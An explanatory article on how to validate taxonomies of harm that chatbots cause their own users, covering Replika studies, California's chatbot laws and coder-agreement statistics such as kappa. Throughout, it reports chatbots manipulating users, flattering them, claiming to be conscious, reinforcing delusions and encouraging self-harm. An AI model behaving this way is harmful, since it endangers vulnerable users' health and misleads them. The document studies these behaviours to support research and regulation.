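# How to validate a taxonomy of AI-induced user harm before regulators adopt it

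## What taxonomies of AI-induced user harm are and why regulators need them

A taxonomy of AI-induced user harm is a set of defined categories, together with rules for assigning cases to them. "AI-induced user harm" means an adverse outcome that arises or worsens through a person's own use of an AI system. The term excludes harm from someone else's use of AI, such as harm to the victim of a deepfake. Typical categories are emotional overreliance, the reinforcement of delusions and the encouragement of self-harm. Most work so far concerns chatbots, particularly companion chatbots, which are designed to act as a friend, partner or confidant.

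The terms used to judge such a taxonomy come mostly from psychology and the social sciences. In a hypothetical case, a fifteen-year-old talks to a companion chatbot for four hours a night, stops seeing her friends and feels sick when the app is down. A coder decides which category her case belongs in, using a codebook of written definitions, examples, and rules about what to include and exclude. A large language model that does this job is called an LLM judge. One coder may file the case under dependency and another under damaged relationships. Reliability is the degree to which independent coders, or the same coder a month later, classify the same case alike. Researchers often express it as kappa, which corrects for the agreement coders would reach by chance, so that 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

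Coders can agree that a user is dependent on a chatbot and still be wrong, because dependence is a construct, something that nobody can observe directly and that coders have to infer from things like hours of use. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the claim that a category captures what it names. For dependence, this means evidence that the people in the category are dependent on the chatbot, and not just lonely or already depressed when they installed it. Attribution is the judgement that AI use caused or worsened the outcome. A risk behaviour is an observable act that may lead to harm but is not itself the harm, such as a chatbot telling a user that her friends will never understand her. A severity scale grades the harm once it has happened, from a few bad nights to a hospital admission, with a stated criterion for each grade.

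Psychiatry has long faced these problems. The American Psychiatric Association's Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM) lists disorders and the criteria for diagnosing each. Clinicians, researchers, insurers and courts rely on it, and psychiatrists have spent decades testing whether two clinicians who see the same patient make the same diagnosis.

### A taxonomy built from conversations

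Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) built the taxonomy in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* from records of what the chatbot Replika had written to its users. Replika is a companion app that launched in 2017 and had over 10 million users by 2023. Many of them post screenshots of their conversations on a Reddit forum. The researchers downloaded six years of that forum, up to March 2023, and extracted the text from the images. This gave them 35,390 conversation excerpts, each with its accompanying post, from 10,149 users.

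The researchers took the categories for their first codebook from existing lists of AI harms, such as emotional and interpersonal harm, loss of agency and financial loss. When two researchers tried it on 400 excerpts, the team found notable discrepancies. The categories described outcomes and had no place for manipulation, sexual harassment or infidelity, which appeared in the conversations. The team then rebuilt the codebook around the chatbot's behaviour, using concepts from research on human relationships, and arrived at 12 behaviours. A second round of coding added one more, and the researchers grouped the 13 into six categories.

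| Category | Behaviours within it | Share of harmful instances |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | Sexual misconduct, antisocial behaviour, physical aggression | 34.3% |
| Relational transgression | Disregard, control, manipulation, infidelity | 25.9% |
| Mis/disinformation | (not subdivided) | 18.7% |
| Verbal abuse and hate | Verbal abuse, biased opinion | 9.4% |
| Substance abuse and self-harm | Substance abuse, self-harm and suicide | 7.4% |
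| Privacy violations | (not subdivided) | 4.1% |

The shares measure the number of instances, not their severity. In the table, Replika's false statement that the French Open is a golf tournament counts as one case of misinformation, and its reply telling a user who planned to die the next day to do it mindfully counts as one case of self-harm.

Zhang and colleagues also sorted the chatbot's part in each interaction into four roles, according to who started the harmful behaviour and how directly the AI took part. A perpetrator starts the behaviour and carries it out, for instance by insulting the user. An instigator raises the subject but leaves the act to the user, for instance by promoting drug use. When the user starts the behaviour, the chatbot is a facilitator if it helps or joins in, and an enabler if it encourages the user or merely fails to object. The roles are meant to help assign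 responsibility. The researchers suggest holding a perpetrator's developers responsible for the behaviour itself, and an enabler's developers responsible for missing safeguards.

The researchers mostly tested reliability. Two people independently coded a fresh set of 400 excerpts with the revised codebook and reached a kappa above 0.67 in every harm category, which the researchers call acceptable. The coders then split another 1,200 excerpts, so only one person read each. To code the rest, the team gave the definitions and examples to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Its kappa against the human coding of the first 2,000 excerpts was 0.66. It coded the remaining 33,390 alone, and when the researchers checked 30 excerpts it had labelled harmful in each category, kappa was 0.75.

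That last check could catch false alarms but not misses, because it drew only on excerpts the model had already flagged. The human coders found harmful content in 454 of their 2,000 randomly chosen excerpts, or 22.7 per cent, but the figure for the full set, which the model coded almost entirely, is 29.3 per cent. Sampling chance would explain a difference of one or two percentage points, but not more than six, so the model probably applied the codebook's definition of harm more loosely than the human coders did. At the human coders' rate, the full set would contain about 8,000 harmful excerpts rather than the published 10,371. The researchers give no agreement figure for the four roles.

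The study offers much less evidence of validity, as its authors acknowledge. They counted harm as actual where a user reported it or reacted with sadness, anger or fear, and as potential where the behaviour could plausibly lead to something bad. Many posts recorded no reaction, and the study did not examine the consequences for users' mental health. The excerpts are also the ones that people thought worth posting, so the 29.3 per cent figure does not measure how often ordinary Replika conversations go wrong. The data stop in March 2023, and several generations of chatbots have appeared since then.

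### A taxonomy built from literature

*A broad taxonomy of AI chatbot harms caused to individual users*, by Markham, Remfry and colleagues, is based on a narrative review, in which researchers read and summarise a body of writing without a fixed statistical procedure for combining it. They used sources from 2024 and 2025, and included news and technology journalism alongside academic work because they thought the field moves too fast for journals alone. The taxonomy has 11 groups of harm, each with a definition and summary. Six concern what the chatbot or its maker does: manipulating the user's emotions, showing sexual content, giving false information, spreading demographic bias, exploiting the user financially, and exploiting the user's personal data. The other five are effects on the user: addiction or overdependency, weaker critical thinking, damage to relationships with other people,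 more uniform language, and physical or psychological harm.

This list covers harms well beyond companion apps. It includes, for example, a student who stops thinking through her own essays, which the Replika taxonomy does not cover. In their abstract, Markham and colleagues mention no trial with coders or measure of agreement. They offer the list as a starting point and invite additions, which is reasonable for a literature review but makes the list a poor basis for a legal duty.

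The list has also changed. What appears to be an earlier version of *A broad taxonomy of AI chatbot harms caused to individual users* had 13 groups, including "harmful ideation and dangerous advice" and "impact on work opportunities", which have since been removed. The earlier list had an obvious category for a case in which a chatbot told someone to take a dangerous dose of a medicine, but under the current 11 groups a coder could choose false information, or physical or psychological harm, or both. Revision is normal in a young field, but an agency that had collected a year of reports under the 13 groups could not compare them with a year under the 11 without recoding the cases.

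### The law already uses such categories

Legislators have begun regulating chatbots before these questions are settled. JCOTS's *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), from Virginia's legislative commission on technology and science, reviews a year of chatbot laws in other US states, along with proposals in Congress and two Virginia bills. California has gone furthest in writing categories of harm into its statutes, which it has done twice.

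The first law, SB 243, dates from 2025 and requires operators of companion chatbots to keep a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. From 1 July 2027, each operator must also report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which publishes the data. According to the enacted text in LegiScan's *CA SB243*, the report contains only the number of crisis referrals in the preceding year and the operator's protocols for handling suicidal ideation. Operators must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but the reporting section doesn't specify a method or a standard of evidence.

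The second law is SB 1119, or Adam's Law, named for Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, along with 12 other bills on children's safety online. LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2026) shows that the Senate moved a sister bill, AB 2023, to the inactive file on 30 August, a day before the Assembly passed SB 1119. According to LegiScan's record of SB 1119, the law amends a neighbouring section of SB 243 but leaves the section on annual reports unchanged, so operators will have to comply with both laws.

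SB 1119 centres on the term "covered harm". The enacted text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, defines it as any of four harms "caused by the child's use of a companion chatbot": reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm; "severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a reasonable child"; a highly offensive intrusion on legally protected privacy; and unlawful discrimination. An earlier draft, which a California State Assembly committee analysis describes, used "proximately caused", a legal term that limits liability to consequences closely enough connected to the act. The final version drops the adverb but still requires causation, and the definition gives no method for deciding whether a child's chatbot use caused a given harm.

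The psychological limb of the definition requires several judgements. "Severe" presupposes a severity scale, which the definition does not supply. The "reasonable child" resembles the reasonable person of negligence law, an imagined figure of ordinary sensitivity. It is unclear how the test treats a child whom a chatbot harms because she was already ill, when another child would not have been harmed. Courts may well find an answer in existing doctrine, but an engineer evaluating a chatbot before its release has no such doctrine to use.

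Engineers will also have to evaluate companion chatbots for the harms the law covers. From July 2027, an operator must carry out a risk assessment before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, and the assessment must summarize the results of any evaluation of each covered harm. The operator must describe its methods, cite the public benchmarks and research it consulted, and explain why if it used only public benchmarks. The first independent audits are due by the start of 2029, or before release for products that launch after that. Operators with under $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032. Newsom signed bills that create a state registry of AI auditors the day before he signed Adam's Law, according to Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026).

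Operators that admit children must also take reasonable measures against 14 kinds of chatbot output, which are risk behaviours rather than harms. Some, such as a claim to be human, are fairly easy to recognise. Others, such as "encouraging reliance on the companion chatbot for emotional support" and praise "disproportionate to the context", need a codebook. The statute refers to "widely adopted clinical standards or guidelines" for self-harm and disordered eating, but no such standard exists for flattery.

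Penalties and lawsuits depend on these distinctions. A public prosecutor can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm from certain violations can also sue, but emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress". This is a second threshold for psychological harm, worded differently from the first, and the statute does not specify how the two relate.

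The international definitions are even less specific about psychological harm. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, which include deaths and serious harm to a person's health. The definition neither mentions psychological harm nor excludes it. Many chatbots fall outside the high-risk class, but developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report. The July 2025 voluntary code of practice for those developers counts serious harm to mental as well as physical health. The OECD's 2024 definition of an AI incident covers injury or harm to the health of a person or group, and its 2025 framework for reporting incidents lists psychological harm as a separate type. None of these definitions specifies how severe a mental effect must be before it counts.

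### What poor categories lead to

The problem will probably appear first in California's annual reports. In an invented example, two companies each have a million users, of whom 1,000 express suicidal thoughts during the year, and each company issues one referral per user it flags. The first company's detector flags 90 per cent of the 1,000 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everybody else, so the company reports 10,890 referrals. The second company's detector flags half of the 1,000 and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everybody else, so the company reports 1,499. Anyone who compares the published numbers will think the first product is about seven times as dangerous, even though both companies have the same number of users expressing suicidal thoughts and the first company refers more of them.

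Harms that fit no category go unrecorded. A man who becomes convinced, over weeks of conversation with a chatbot, that his neighbours are spying on him will not appear in an SB 243 report unless he also mentions suicide. People have begun to informally call delusions that emerge or worsen during sustained chatbot use "AI psychosis", but the term has no operational definition that an operator could use to count cases. Zhang and colleagues noticed what their first codebook had missed because they were reading the conversations themselves, which a regulator who receives only totals cannot do.

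Loose categories can also lead regulators to blame the wrong product. Some Replika users gave the chatbot a virtual gun or knife for fun to see what it would do, and some of them reported that it acted out a murder. Under the 13 behaviours, this scene is coded as antisocial behaviour, and so is a chatbot proposing a bank robbery unprompted. A company whose users like to provoke its chatbot would therefore look worse than a competitor whose users don't. The four roles are meant to distinguish what the user started from what the AI started, but they are the part of the taxonomy without a published agreement figure.

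## Deciding what the taxonomy classifies and whether it covers the right harms

Anyone who builds a taxonomy has to choose whether its categories will describe what the AI did, what the user did, what happened to the user, or the causal link between the chatbot and the outcome. The Replika researchers, for example, switched from classifying outcomes to classifying the chatbot's behaviour.

An invented chat history shows why it matters what a taxonomy classifies. Every night for three weeks, a warehouse worker talks to a chatbot about a pattern he has noticed in the numbers on delivery labels. The chatbot tells him six times that he has made a historic discovery, and twice that their conversations have made it conscious. He writes four times that he has stayed up all night to keep going, and once that he no longer answers his sister's calls. In the third week he loses his job. A few days later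 his sister takes him to hospital, where doctors admit him with delusions. A psychiatrist who reads the log concludes that the chatbot made the delusions worse. The chatbot played no part in the job loss, because the warehouse announced the layoffs before he installed the app.

| Unit | What a coder counts | Count | What the coder needs to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI behaviour | Six claims of a discovery, two of consciousness | 8 | The chatbot's messages |
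| User behaviour | Four sleepless nights, one broken-off contact | 5 | The user's messages |
| Outcome | Job loss, hospital admission | 2 | The user's life outside the chat |
| Causal link | Hospital admission | 1 | The log, the user's life, and grounds for judging what would have happened without the chatbot |

All four counts are correct, and each can change without the others. A novelist who wants a story about a prophet could get the same eight messages from the chatbot and be asleep by eleven, which would give counts of 8, 0, 0 and 0.

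*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbot use. It uses separate codes for the user's messages and the chatbot's. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5 per cent of their messages, and the chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2 per cent of theirs. How common a behaviour appears also depends on whether messages or people are counted. The chatbots' claims of sentience, for example, appeared in the logs of 18 of the 19 people. The paper also reports 69 confirmed messages in which a user expressed suicidal thoughts, which is a count of messages and not of people.

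### Classifying only what the AI does

In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), Microsoft researchers Akpinar, Kim and colleagues argue for classifying only AI behaviour. They say nobody can identify psychological harm from a single exchange, because it depends on the user's circumstances and may build up over many conversations. An affectionate reply can be harmless to one person but deepen another's attachment to the chatbot. The company running the chatbot can't see most of the relevant facts about the user, but it can see and change what its model writes.

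One taxonomy covers eight chatbot behaviours. Four are claims that a chatbot makes about itself: that it is conscious, has lived a human life, has a body, or feels emotions. The other four are asking the user to stay for the chatbot's sake, presenting itself as a substitute for human relationships, promising to agree with the user regardless of the evidence, and helping the user violate someone else's privacy. To be included, a behaviour had to have a plausible route to psychological harm, have a definition narrow enough to annotate reliably, and be measurable from a single reply.

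Labelled examples of such behaviour are scarce, so the team generated its own. Software wrote prompts to provoke each behaviour, several models answered them, and an LLM judge scored the 47,062 responses on all eight behaviours. One human annotator checked 644 selected responses and agreed with the judge's labels 92.4 per cent of the time overall, but only 83.1 per cent for the behaviour with the lowest agreement.

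In the best detector, a classifier that needed little compute picked out suspicious replies, and an LLM judge then confirmed or rejected them. Averaged over the eight behaviours, 86 per cent of its flags matched the annotator's labels, and it found 76 per cent of the instances the annotator had marked. Its F1 score, which combines those two rates, was 0.79, where 1 is perfect. Claims of emotion were the hardest to detect, and no system scored above 0.58 on them.

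These results are encouraging evidence that software can find eight defined behaviours, but with only one annotator, nobody knows whether a second person would have read the definitions the same way. The results also don't show whether the behaviours hurt anyone. Akpinar and colleagues leave the link to users' outcomes for future work and warn against treating a detection as evidence that a particular user came to harm. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a set of chatbot tests that drew on listening sessions with more than 30 psychologists, has the same limit. It measures behaviours that its developers regard as precursors of harm, and they note that measuring the harm itself would require observing users over time.

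A regulator who adopts this approach learns nothing about injuries. The detector flagged 1.5 per cent of replies in a sample from WildChat, a large collection of general chatbot conversations, and 14.9 per cent in logs from the people whom Moore and colleagues studied. The behaviours could be contributing to harm, but the difference could also arise because delusions prompt the behaviours. Moore and colleagues selected logs that showed delusions, and a chatbot may start claiming to be conscious because a deluded user keeps insisting that it is. If a company later reported that its rate of flagged replies had fallen from 1.5 to 1 per cent, the regulator could not tell whether the change had prevented any hospital admissions.

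### Recording outcomes, mechanisms and context separately

Morrin (2026) argues for measuring what happens to people. Researchers would record how users change after an exchange, for example in their certainty, sleep, openness to contrary evidence and desire to continue. With users' consent, researchers would also link donated transcripts to later health outcomes. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) likewise proposes evaluating models with interaction scenarios and measures of human impact. Both proposals would give regulators the information they lack under Akpinar and colleagues' approach, but they need volunteers, time and access to sensitive data.

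If a taxonomy admitted only cases with proven causation, it would stay almost empty for years, and the few cases in it would mostly be those that somebody had the money to investigate. JCOTS found that chatbot use correlates with emotional and relational harms, but that there is little scientific evidence so far that design features cause such harms across the population. The causal link may still seem the natural unit to a lawyer, and California's definition of covered harm takes this form.

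Stanford Center for Digital Health's *AI Safety* summarizes a workshop of researchers, company representatives, policymakers and public health experts that suggested a more workable arrangement. Participants stressed the difference between harmful outcomes, the mechanisms that produce them, and the user's social and developmental context. For the warehouse worker, the outcome is a hospital admission with delusions. The likely mechanism is a chatbot that kept confirming his theory, and the context includes his layoff and lack of sleep.

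A case record can have separate fields for the outcome, the chatbot's behaviour, the user's circumstances and attribution, with "unknown" as a permitted answer. The taxonomy's categories should name outcomes, because "harm" refers to an adverse outcome. A family without access to the chat log can still report what happened, and the agency can add the mechanism if the log turns up. The Taxonomy of Relational Risks makes a related distinction between reliance on a chatbot and harm from it.

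Coders will count harms inconsistently if a taxonomy mixes what the chatbot does with what happens to the user. Markham and colleagues list emotional manipulation by the chatbot and overdependency in the user as two groups of harm. If a chatbot manipulates a user into depending on it, two coders who both follow the list will disagree, with one recording two harms and the other recording one.

### Checking that the list covers the right harms

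Content validity is the degree to which a set of categories covers everything it is supposed to cover and nothing else. Akpinar and colleagues did not intend their eight behaviours as a complete list, and as a taxonomy of user harm the list would fail both parts of this test. None of the eight covers encouraging self-harm, and one of them, helping a user spy on his former partner, harms the partner rather than the user.

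To check content validity, the developers first write down whose harm counts, which products it can come from, and what the taxonomy excludes. They then gather candidate harms from several kinds of source and draft the categories. People who didn't help draft them then explain what injury to a user each category describes. If they can't explain a category this way, it probably belongs in another field or should be removed.

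To find out what the taxonomy is missing, coders try to place fresh cases that nobody used in drafting it. If 300 randomly drawn cases all fit, one can be about 95 per cent confident that no more than 1 per cent of the cases in that source fall outside the taxonomy. If only 30 cases are drawn and all fit, that limit rises to about 10 per cent. These limits apply only to the source that supplied the cases, and a harm that never reaches the source will not show up however many cases the coders read.

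Developers should also publish what they removed and why. Moore and colleagues began with 53 codes and ended with 28, which they chose partly for potential harm and partly for how common each code was in the logs. Considering frequency is reasonable for researchers who want to describe typical conversations. But some of the rarest harms are deaths, so a regulator has more reason to keep a rare code.

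### Who is missing from each source

Users know things about chatbot harm that nobody else can observe. Chandra and colleagues, whose work Moore and colleagues build on, surveyed 283 people with lived experience of mental health problems and held workshops with seven people who draw on such experience to advise on technology design. Their taxonomy lists 19 AI behaviours, 21 negative psychological impacts and 15 contexts that influence those impacts, so it already makes the distinctions the Stanford workshop wanted. The impacts include over-reliance, social withdrawal, the triggering of past negative experiences and existential crises, few of which would make the news.

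A survey like this cannot reach people who have died or are too ill to answer. It also works poorly for people who don't think anything is wrong. A man who believes he has awakened a conscious machine, for example, will not report a delusion. Because Chandra and colleagues recruited people with experience of mental health problems, their list may miss harms to people who had no such problems before using a chatbot.

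Press reports have nearly the opposite gaps. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) uses reported cases to model six outcomes: addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. These outcomes lead to lawsuits and front-page stories. The case of a woman who drifted away from her friends for half a year and then recovered has no obvious place among the six, though it would fit easily among the 21 impacts. Psychiatrists writing in Psychiatric Times (2025) searched academic databases as well as news and technology journalism for chatbot harms, with terms such as "AI therapy incidents". They also included adverse effects that appeared during stress tests of chatbots, which can reveal dangerous behaviour even when no user has been hurt. Searches for mental health terms are also unlikely to find a student who has stopped thinking through her own essays.

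Incident databases are larger but have many of the same gaps. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) merged earlier taxonomies and applied the result to 499 publicly reported incidents. It found one harm that the earlier lists lacked, the flooding of places such as magazines' submission portals with AI-generated material. Some codes in its codebook matched none of the incidents.

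Deleting those codes on this evidence would be a mistake. Both databases that Li and colleagues used define an incident as a single event, but dependence and isolation seldom begin with one. Most of the incidents harmed people who were not using the AI, such as the subjects of deepfake pornography. Li and colleagues suggest that the harms their method misses, including addiction, isolation and weaker critical thinking, may fall largely on users. These are among the most important harms for a taxonomy of user harm to get right.

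Experts can identify missing harms and clarify what should count as harm. For *A Risk Taxonomy for Evaluating AI-Powered Psychotherapy Agents*, Steenstra and Bickmore (2025) drafted a list from the literature on psychotherapy risks and showed it to ten psychologists and a lawyer who specialises in healthcare malpractice. The experts pointed out that trauma and abuse were missing. They also explained that good therapy can make a patient feel worse for a while, so distress after a session is not necessarily harm, though a coder with only a transcript could easily mistake it for harm.

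Most of these experts assumed, however, that AI therapy carries basically the same risks as human therapy, possibly to a greater degree. That assumption makes it harder to think of harms with no human counterpart, such as a user's grief when an update changes their chatbot's personality. Clinicians also mostly know about people who seek their care.

Chat logs show what happened in a conversation without relying on anyone's memory, but researchers can only study the logs they are given. Moore and colleagues found many of their participants through a support group, and some had already appeared in the news. The researchers excluded non-English logs and logs without signs of delusion, so their inventory is a poor guide to harms that occur without delusions.

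No single source is enough to check whether a taxonomy covers the right harms, and adding more sources of the same kind doesn't help much. Before adopting a taxonomy, a regulator could ask its developers for a grid with harms down the side, kinds of source across the top, and marks showing where each harm appears. A harm marked in only one column may be a peculiarity of that kind of source, or the other kinds may be unable to capture it.

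### Cases that fit two categories, or none

The warehouse worker has delusions, has stopped sleeping and has cut off his sister. If the rules allow only one label per case, they must specify which harm takes precedence. *Eating disorder NOS (EDNOS)* (Fairburn and Bohn, 2005) describes a "trumping" rule for eating disorders in DSM-IV, the edition of the psychiatric manual then in use. A patient who met the criteria for both anorexia and bulimia received only the anorexia diagnosis. With such a rule, the category totals add up to the number of cases, but they can mislead. If self-harm takes precedence over dependency, the number of dependency cases will fall whenever companies get better at detecting self-harm, even if as many users are dependent as before.

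Li and colleagues recorded no more than the two most severe harms per incident. They judged severity partly by the size of the affected party, from an individual to society as a whole. In a taxonomy of user harm, this rule could leave out the user's own injury when an incident also affected a larger group.

When Li and colleagues could not tell whether anyone had been harmed, they assumed the worst case. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, and the researchers coded the case as though the decision had been wrong and the user had suffered significantly. This assumption is defensible in a survey of possible risks, but in a count of injuries it records cases with missing information as harm.

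It is usually better for a regulator to allow several labels and have coders answer yes or no for every category, as the LLM judge did for Akpinar and colleagues' eight behaviours. A coder who stops at the first category that fits will miss any others. The agency then has to publish the number of injured users as well as the number of labels, or readers will take 140 labels to mean 140 injured users when there were only 100.

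A taxonomy also needs a residual category, usually called "other", for harms that fit nowhere else. Its size is one of the most useful results of a trial. In DSM-IV, the residual category for eating disorders was "eating disorder not otherwise specified", for patients who were clinically ill but met the criteria for neither anorexia nor bulimia. Fairburn and Bohn combined four samples of adult outpatients and found that 60 per cent had this diagnosis, with a range of 50 to 71 per cent across the samples.

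Two faults could have caused this. Some patients narrowly missed a threshold, for instance because they binged slightly less often than the criteria for bulimia required. Others had a mix of anorexia and bulimia features that fit neither definition. To find out which group was larger, Fairburn and Bohn applied looser criteria to their own patient data. The residual shrank only modestly, so most patients probably belonged to the mixed group, and adjusting the thresholds would not have solved the problem.

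They considered three changes: loosening the existing definitions, loosening them and adding a category for mixed cases, or merging everything into a single category of eating disorder. They preferred the second for the short term and the third for the long term, because patients often moved from one diagnosis to another. The developers of a chatbot taxonomy may face the same decision if users keep moving between, for example, emotional overreliance and social withdrawal.

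Patients in the residual category were about as ill as the others, but researchers had barely studied them. Fairburn and Bohn found no studies of treatment for the group as a whole, and in some countries patients with the diagnosis had restricted access to treatment or reimbursement. Chatbot users whose harms are classified as "other" could be similarly neglected if a law attached duties only to the named harms.

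Fairburn and Bohn also objected that the residual diagnosis had no positive criteria, so clinicians had to decide that a patient had an eating disorder without an agreed definition of one. For chatbot harms, coders should use "other" only when there is evidence of an adverse outcome, and should add a short description in their own words. They should also mark whether the case narrowly misses a named category, combines features of several, or resembles none of them, because each requires a different change to the taxonomy. Cases with too little information to classify need a separate code, or poor reporting will look like a gap in the taxonomy.

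A large share of cases coded as "other" is stronger evidence of gaps in a taxonomy than a small share is of good coverage. Markham and colleagues' list, for example, includes a group for physical or psychological harm, which could take in almost any case that a coder didn't know where to put. Before treating a low figure for "other" as a good sign, someone should read a sample of cases from the broadest categories to see what they contain.

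## How agreement between coders is calculated

When coders answer yes or no for every category, each category gets a table of four counts: cases where both coders find the harm, only the first does, only the second does, and neither does. The usual measures of agreement are all calculated from these four counts, but different measures can support opposite conclusions about the same codebook.

### Raw agreement, kappa and positive agreement

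In a hypothetical trial, two coders read 1,000 conversations from a general-purpose chatbot and check each one for a rare harm, delusions that worsened during the chat. They then read 1,000 logs from a support group for heavy users and check each one for a common harm, emotional overreliance.

| | Rare harm | Common harm |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders mark it | 10 | 490 |
| Only the first coder marks it | 10 | 10 |
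| Only the second coder marks it | 10 | 10 |
| Neither marks it | 970 | 490 |
| Raw agreement | 98% | 98% |
| Chance agreement | 96.08% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| Positive agreement | 50% | 98% |

Raw agreement, also called observed agreement, is the share of cases on which the coders give the same answer. For the rare harm it is (10 + 970) / 1,000, or 98 per cent. It is this high mainly because the coders found no sign of the harm in 970 of the 980 cases on which they agreed. The textbook chapter *Reliability and measurement error* gives a more extreme example, in which two radiologists each call 5 of 200 images abnormal and never pick the same one, yet agree on 95 per cent of the images.

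The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to deal with this. He described it as the proportion of agreement that remains after removing chance agreement, according to Gwet's handbook chapter *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*. Chance agreement is how often the coders would agree if each kept marking the same share of cases but their choices had nothing to do with each other. In the rare-harm trial each coder marks 2 per cent. Both would mark the same conversation 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04 per cent of the time, and both would leave it unmarked 0.98 × 0.98 = 96.04 per cent of the time, which adds up to 96.08 per cent. The formula is then

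kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) = 0.49

Only 3.92 percentage points of agreement were possible beyond chance, and the coders achieved 1.92 of them. For the common harm, chance agreement is only 50 per cent, so the same 98 per cent raw agreement gives a kappa of 0.96.

When both coders mark the same number of cases, kappa also equals the difference between two probabilities. If the first coder marked a conversation for the rare harm, the probability that the second did too is 10 in 20, or 50 per cent. If the first coder left it unmarked, the probability that the second marked it is 10 in 980, or about 1 per cent. The difference, and therefore kappa, is 0.49.

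Positive agreement leaves out the cases that neither coder marked. It is twice the number of joint marks divided by the total number of marks from both coders, so for the rare harm it is 20 / 40, or 50 per cent. The F1 score that Akpinar and colleagues used to judge their detectors is calculated the same way. Negative agreement is the same calculation for the "no" answers and comes to 99 per cent here. De Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013), in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen’s κ*, recommend reporting both figures to clinicians, because a doctor who has made a diagnosis wants to know how likely a colleague is to make the same one.

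A regulator would use these figures for different purposes. With 98 per cent raw agreement, an agency that has two people read every file can expect to settle about 20 disputes per thousand files. If a company can be fined for each conversation that a coder marks, positive agreement matters more, because a second reader would confirm only half of the marks for the rare harm. Kappa better indicates whether coders can distinguish the category from everything else in that set of conversations. De Vet and colleagues advise against kappa in clinical practice but accept a measure of this kind for evaluating a new classification system.

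Raw agreement alone isn't enough to answer that last question, even when it is high. Akpinar and colleagues' annotator agreed with their LLM judge on 92.4 per cent of labels. That would give a kappa of 0.85 if each had found a behaviour in half of the responses, but only 0.20 if each had found it in 5 per cent.

### The dispute over rare categories

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described two paradoxes of kappa in 1990. Kappa can be low when raw agreement is high, as in the rare-harm trial. It can also be higher when coders disagree about how common something is than when they agree, as Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014) explain in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*.

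Suppose two coders agree on 60 of 100 cases. If each finds the harm in 60 cases, and they share 40 of those, kappa is 0.17. If one finds it in 70 cases and the other in only 30, all of which the first coder also marked, kappa is 0.31. Raw agreement is the same, but the agreement expected by chance falls from 52 to 42 per cent. Langenbucher, Labouvie and Morgenstern (1996) discuss a sensible response from psychiatric research in *Measuring Diagnostic Agreement*. When two raters find a condition at significantly different rates, researchers suspect that the raters are diagnosing different things and don't treat the result as a test of reliability. Anyone reading a kappa therefore needs to know how many cases each coder marked.

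The first paradox is harder to settle. If two coders each catch 90 per cent of true cases, wrongly mark 1 per cent of the rest, and make their mistakes independently, their kappa is 0.80 when half of the conversations contain the harm but 0.42 when only 1 per cent do. Critics of kappa object that the coders are equally skilled in both cases, so a measure of their reliability shouldn't fall by almost half.

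Defenders of kappa can reply that coders' marks are less trustworthy when true cases are rare. In 1,000 conversations with 500 true cases, each coder marks about 455, and 450 of those are right. With 10 true cases, each coder marks about 19, and only 9 are right. A low kappa then correctly indicates that the codebook isn't precise enough to find something this rare. Psychiatric News' *DSM Developers Employ Strategies to Strengthen Diagnostic Reliability* reports a similar reading by the statistician Helena Kraemer, who treats kappa as a ratio of signal to noise, so the same amount of noise lowers kappa more when there is little signal. Kraemer's *Ramifications of a population model for κ as a coefficient of reliability* (1979) had already proposed defining kappa for a population instead of only as a calculation. On that view, a codebook's kappa depends on who the coders are and what kind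 of case they are coding.

De Vet and colleagues make a similar point with weighing scales. An error of half a kilogram hardly matters for telling adults apart, but it makes the scales useless for newborn babies, whose weights differ much less. They conclude that doctors should be told the error itself. I think both sides can accept the comparison. Their disagreement is mostly about whether one wants to know the size of the error or whether the scales are good enough to tell babies apart.

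Some psychiatric researchers wanted to avoid the problem by not using kappa when the base rate is 5 per cent or lower. Langenbucher and colleagues point out that this would rule out reliability tests in most general-population samples. It would also rule them out for many chatbot harms.

They also questioned whether coders' error rates stay fixed as the base rate changes. They interviewed 370 substance users and compared each person's diagnoses under two editions of the DSM. For opiate dependence, kappa was 0.90 among all participants, of whom about 16 per cent had the diagnosis. Among those with at least one symptom of dependence, about two-thirds had the diagnosis and kappa fell to 0.73. Kappa was higher in the full sample, even though the diagnosis was rarer there, because that sample included many people who had hardly used opiates and who were easy to rule out under both editions. The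 study compared two sets of diagnostic criteria, not two coders, but the same thing could happen with chatbot logs. A codebook for delusions would seem more reliable in a trial filled with requests for recipes than in a trial that included novelists writing about prophets.

### AC1 and its critics

Kilem Gwet proposed a different correction for chance, AC1, in *Computing inter‐rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008). He objects that kappa calculates chance agreement as though the coders' answers were unrelated in every case, when competent coders guess only in some. AC1 assumes that a coder who guesses is equally likely to answer yes or no. Nobody can observe which answers were guesses, so Gwet estimates their share from how evenly the answers split between yes and no. He treats a more even split as a sign of more guessing.

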